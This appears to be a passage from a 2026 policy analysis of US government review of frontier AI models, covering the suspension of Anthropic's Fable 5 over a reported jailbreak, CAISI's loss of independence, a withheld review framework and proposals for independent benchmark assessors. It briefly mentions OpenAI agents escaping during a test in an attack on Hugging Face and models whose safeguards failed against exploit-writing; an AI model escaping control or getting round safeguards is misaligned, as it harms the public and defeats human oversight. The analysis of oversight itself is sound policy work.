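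Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's AI reviews, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It also alleges that the government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model.

The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House after the company's researchers found the method. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Journal, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS News that officials feared users could get help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms. He also said officials had released little about what the researchers had found.

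Anthropic called the method a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a way past a model's safeguards that works only in limited circumstances. It argued that models already on the market posed the same risks, and that such a finding was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. According to Ramkumar, many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter objecting that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders", who were using them to find and repair flaws in software.

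Anthropic's defence is about uplift, because switching off Fable 5 prevents hardly any attacks if an attacker can get the same help from another model. The government could reply that Fable 5 was more capable than its rivals, so getting past its safeguards gave an attacker more help. To settle this, somebody would have to remove or bypass the safeguards of several models and compare how much each one helps with the same attacks. Neither side has published such a comparison.

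Either side could also cite the number of users. A recall is disruptive when 200 million people rely on a product. But if one in a million of them wanted to use it for an attack, that would be 200 people, and a method one of them discovered could spread to the others within hours.

A rule for recalling models would have to state how often a bypass must work, what kind of help it must unlock, and how the result must compare with those of other models. It could not ban every model that somebody can trick, because that would also have kept OpenAI's Astra off the market. Without a published rule, Anthropic could not have known before it released Fable 5 which test results would lead to a suspension, and outsiders could not tell afterwards whether the government had applied the same standard to everyone.

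The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

The best evidence against a vendetta is that officials also worried about OpenAI's model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in late June the administration asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. But the administration made this request before the release, and OpenAI could negotiate, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after the model was out. The timing of the two releases might explain the difference, as might Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

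Foreign users had even less say than Anthropic. Several allied governments were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and lost access to it because of a dispute in Washington. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country which depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security points out that the president had raised the same concern about American security in a memorandum issued a week before the directive. The memorandum instructed agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

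### How the suspension ended

In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models after 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). No benchmark can measure alignment with a country's interests, so the statement gave other labs little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

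Anthropic announced that it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release and would set up research teams to address the government's concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is and a shared plan for responding to one. Such a scale could provide the threshold that was missing in June. But the companies would write it themselves, including Amazon, whose chief executive had raised the alarm about Fable 5.

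Under the executive order, giving the government early access is voluntary. Anthropic promised that access on the same day its suspension ended. The company was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would have to consider the risk of another shutdown. Other labs can decline to take part, but they now know that the Commerce Department can stop a model within hours. An article by Adam Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title.

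Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, accept that some government review is probably necessary, but think that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority will do little for safety. A lab might pass such a review because it has good relations with officials. They also fear that labs will become less open. An executive whose researchers discover a dangerous biological ability in an unreleased model may hesitate to tell the government if the likely response is a ban, and no law requires disclosure. Defenders would then lose time they need to prepare, since developing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing software.

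A review focused on release may also miss dangers inside the lab, such as the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### The centre that stopped publishing

Until June, the public could read some of the government's test results. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that labs gave it versions with weaker safeguards.

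On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. A letter of 26 June from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican, supported the order's aim of protecting critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that researchers and companies build on published evaluations, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He also wanted the public to keep seeing how Chinese models compared with American ones.

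Some assessments of Chinese models still appeared. In July CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write tools for exploiting software flaws or attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's permission.

In a 2026 letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He pointed out that the administration itself, in its AI plan of July 2025, had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. He asked Lutnick to explain the change by 1 September.

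Security alone does not easily explain these decisions. Officials published the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards are weak, which helps hackers find a useful tool, but the centre reportedly withheld findings on how a Chinese chatbot describes the Communist Party, which are of no use to hackers. Officials may have thought that American companies needed a warning about Kimi K3, and that attackers would soon find its weaknesses anyway because they could download it. This would justify publishing the assessment, but not explain why findings on propaganda became too sensitive to publish.

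The centre lost two directors in the same months. Khanna writes that the administration removed the AI researcher Collin Burns after four days in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director. In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. METR raised commitments of seven times that amount in six months.

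Control has also moved towards the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

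Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because an evaluator with a larger budget but no right to publish would produce better evidence, but only the White House and the labs might see it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill in June that would at least give the centre a basis in law.

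### Sixty withheld pages

The administration finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by its August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. Asked about the secrecy, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

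So the companies with the most to gain from knowing the rules read them first. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the document published. A start-up that has to guess whether its next model will need a month of government testing cannot plan a launch as well as a rival that has read the rules. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

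On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. It sued the agencies on 1 September.

The complaint contrasts this secrecy with what followed the attack on Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and the outside investigators had published long reports on how the company's agents escaped. People working to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, so they may be duplicating its work or leaving a gap they assume it has covered.

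The government answered on 30 October, withholding all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises an index that describes each document without revealing its contents.

| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within the government |
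| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within the government |
| 28 emails and letters to labs about trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. In August the White House described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps that description was mistaken, or somebody classified the document later, or only part of it is secret. If only part is secret, the law normally requires an agency to release the rest, but the government says it cannot usefully separate out any of the 60 pages. A judge can examine the documents in private and rule on these claims, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

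In the index, the government offered the draft order of 24 May as its only record on legal authority. The draft discusses the powers of the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers, but the public cannot see the conclusions. The dates in the index suggest that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern their selection.

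Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration, without any law from Congress, now decides which companies may sell their models and who may use them. This claim goes further than the order, which lets labs refuse to take part, but it is closer to the truth for companies that remember the suspension of Fable 5. Protect Democracy (2026) also submitted an article to the court warning that a process based on White House discretion may "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance".

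The secrecy also affects other governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that nobody outside the framework could tell whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it gives American agencies exclusive access for 30 days, Britain's AISI would have no time to test a model before a lab launches it on day 31. British ministers could not plan for such a rule without knowing whether it exists.

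### What secrecy protects

The benchmark's tasks are secret for good reason. An adversary who read them could work out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. If the tasks covered 50 kinds of software flaw, for example, a foreign intelligence service that knew the list could concentrate on a 51st. Labs could also misuse the tasks by training a model to fail them but still solve slightly different problems.

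The threshold is less sensitive. If a model is covered once it solves 60 tasks out of 100, knowing that number would be of little use to a hacker who hasn't seen the tasks. It could help a lab that wanted to keep its model just below the threshold, but labs are the outsiders most likely to learn the number anyway, because the order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, expects that participating companies will learn how their own models score but the public will not.

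A secret threshold also makes favouritism harder to detect. Suppose two labs submit models that each solve 58 tasks. An official could keep the threshold at 60 for one lab and lower it to 55 for the other, and neither lab could show that it had been treated differently. Secrecy would also hide an honest mistake. There is no public evidence of either, but an honest official would have no way to prove that neither had happened.

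Whether to publish results for individual models is a harder question. A report that one American model is unusually good at breaking into hospital computer systems would help criminals choose which model to use. But an evaluator can give the lab time to fix a problem before publishing. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent institute, described how CAISI and AISI found security weaknesses in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies made improvements and then published accounts of them. Software researchers routinely handle newly discovered flaws this way, so a ban on publication is not the only way to keep results from attackers.

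The secrecy of the framework is the hardest to defend. The framework presumably describes how a lab submits a model, how long officials keep it and how they select partners. The government claims that disclosing it could cause grave damage to national security, and some detail in its seven pages might. But the published order already reveals the 30-day period, the NSA's role and the existence of trusted partners, and nobody has suggested that publishing the order helped hackers.

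Hickok compares the scheme with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies combine published criteria with public comment and records that courts can examine. The comparison is limited because publishing a hacking test might help an attacker, a risk that publishing the rules of a clinical trial does not create. She is more convincing when she objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Auditors with security clearances could check the threshold and how it is used without publishing any of the tasks.

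She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA, an intelligence agency, to certify AI systems for them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are also wary of security agencies, which they think tend towards secrecy and central control and have little experience of regulating domestic businesses. They would start with voluntary reviews led by CAISI, which has more AI expertise than most agencies and better relations with the labs. But CAISI's director resigned shortly before their article appeared in July, and the centre has since lost much of its separation from the White House.

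### Checking the NSA's benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that the benchmark stay classified but that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

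These centres take no money from the labs whose models they would assess, so they would have no reason to please a lab to win repeat business. However, many of them depend on contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so an assessor that told the NSA its benchmark was faulty would be criticising part of its own customer. The assessor would be harder to ignore if it also reported to Congress.

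Suppose an assessor reran the benchmark and found that a model solved 64 tasks when it could search the web and 52 when it could not. If the threshold were 60, the model would be covered only with web search. The NSA's experts might have chosen either setting for a sound technical reason, without noticing that their choice decided the outcome. A second team with access to the tasks could point this out before the decision, but a journalist or a rival lab could never discover it.

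The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A company might qualify by running a power grid or maintaining software that thousands of hospitals use. Early access is valuable because a company that can search its own code with the best model may repair flaws weeks before its competitors know about them. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, independent and open-source developers have no apparent way to become partners, although large companies also depend on their code.

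When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it alone decided who could use the model first. The government now shares that decision, but a company left out still has no published criteria to cite and no one to appeal to. In the lawsuit, the government argues that the partners' names should stay secret because they come from labs' confidential customer lists. That may justify withholding the names but not the criteria, which officials could publish without naming any customer.

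An additional assessor would take time, which the federation considers manageable because the research centres already have the necessary contracts and facilities. But a ten-day check would leave the agencies 20 days of the 30-day period for their own tests, unless the assessor checked the benchmark in advance and looked again only at models close to the threshold.
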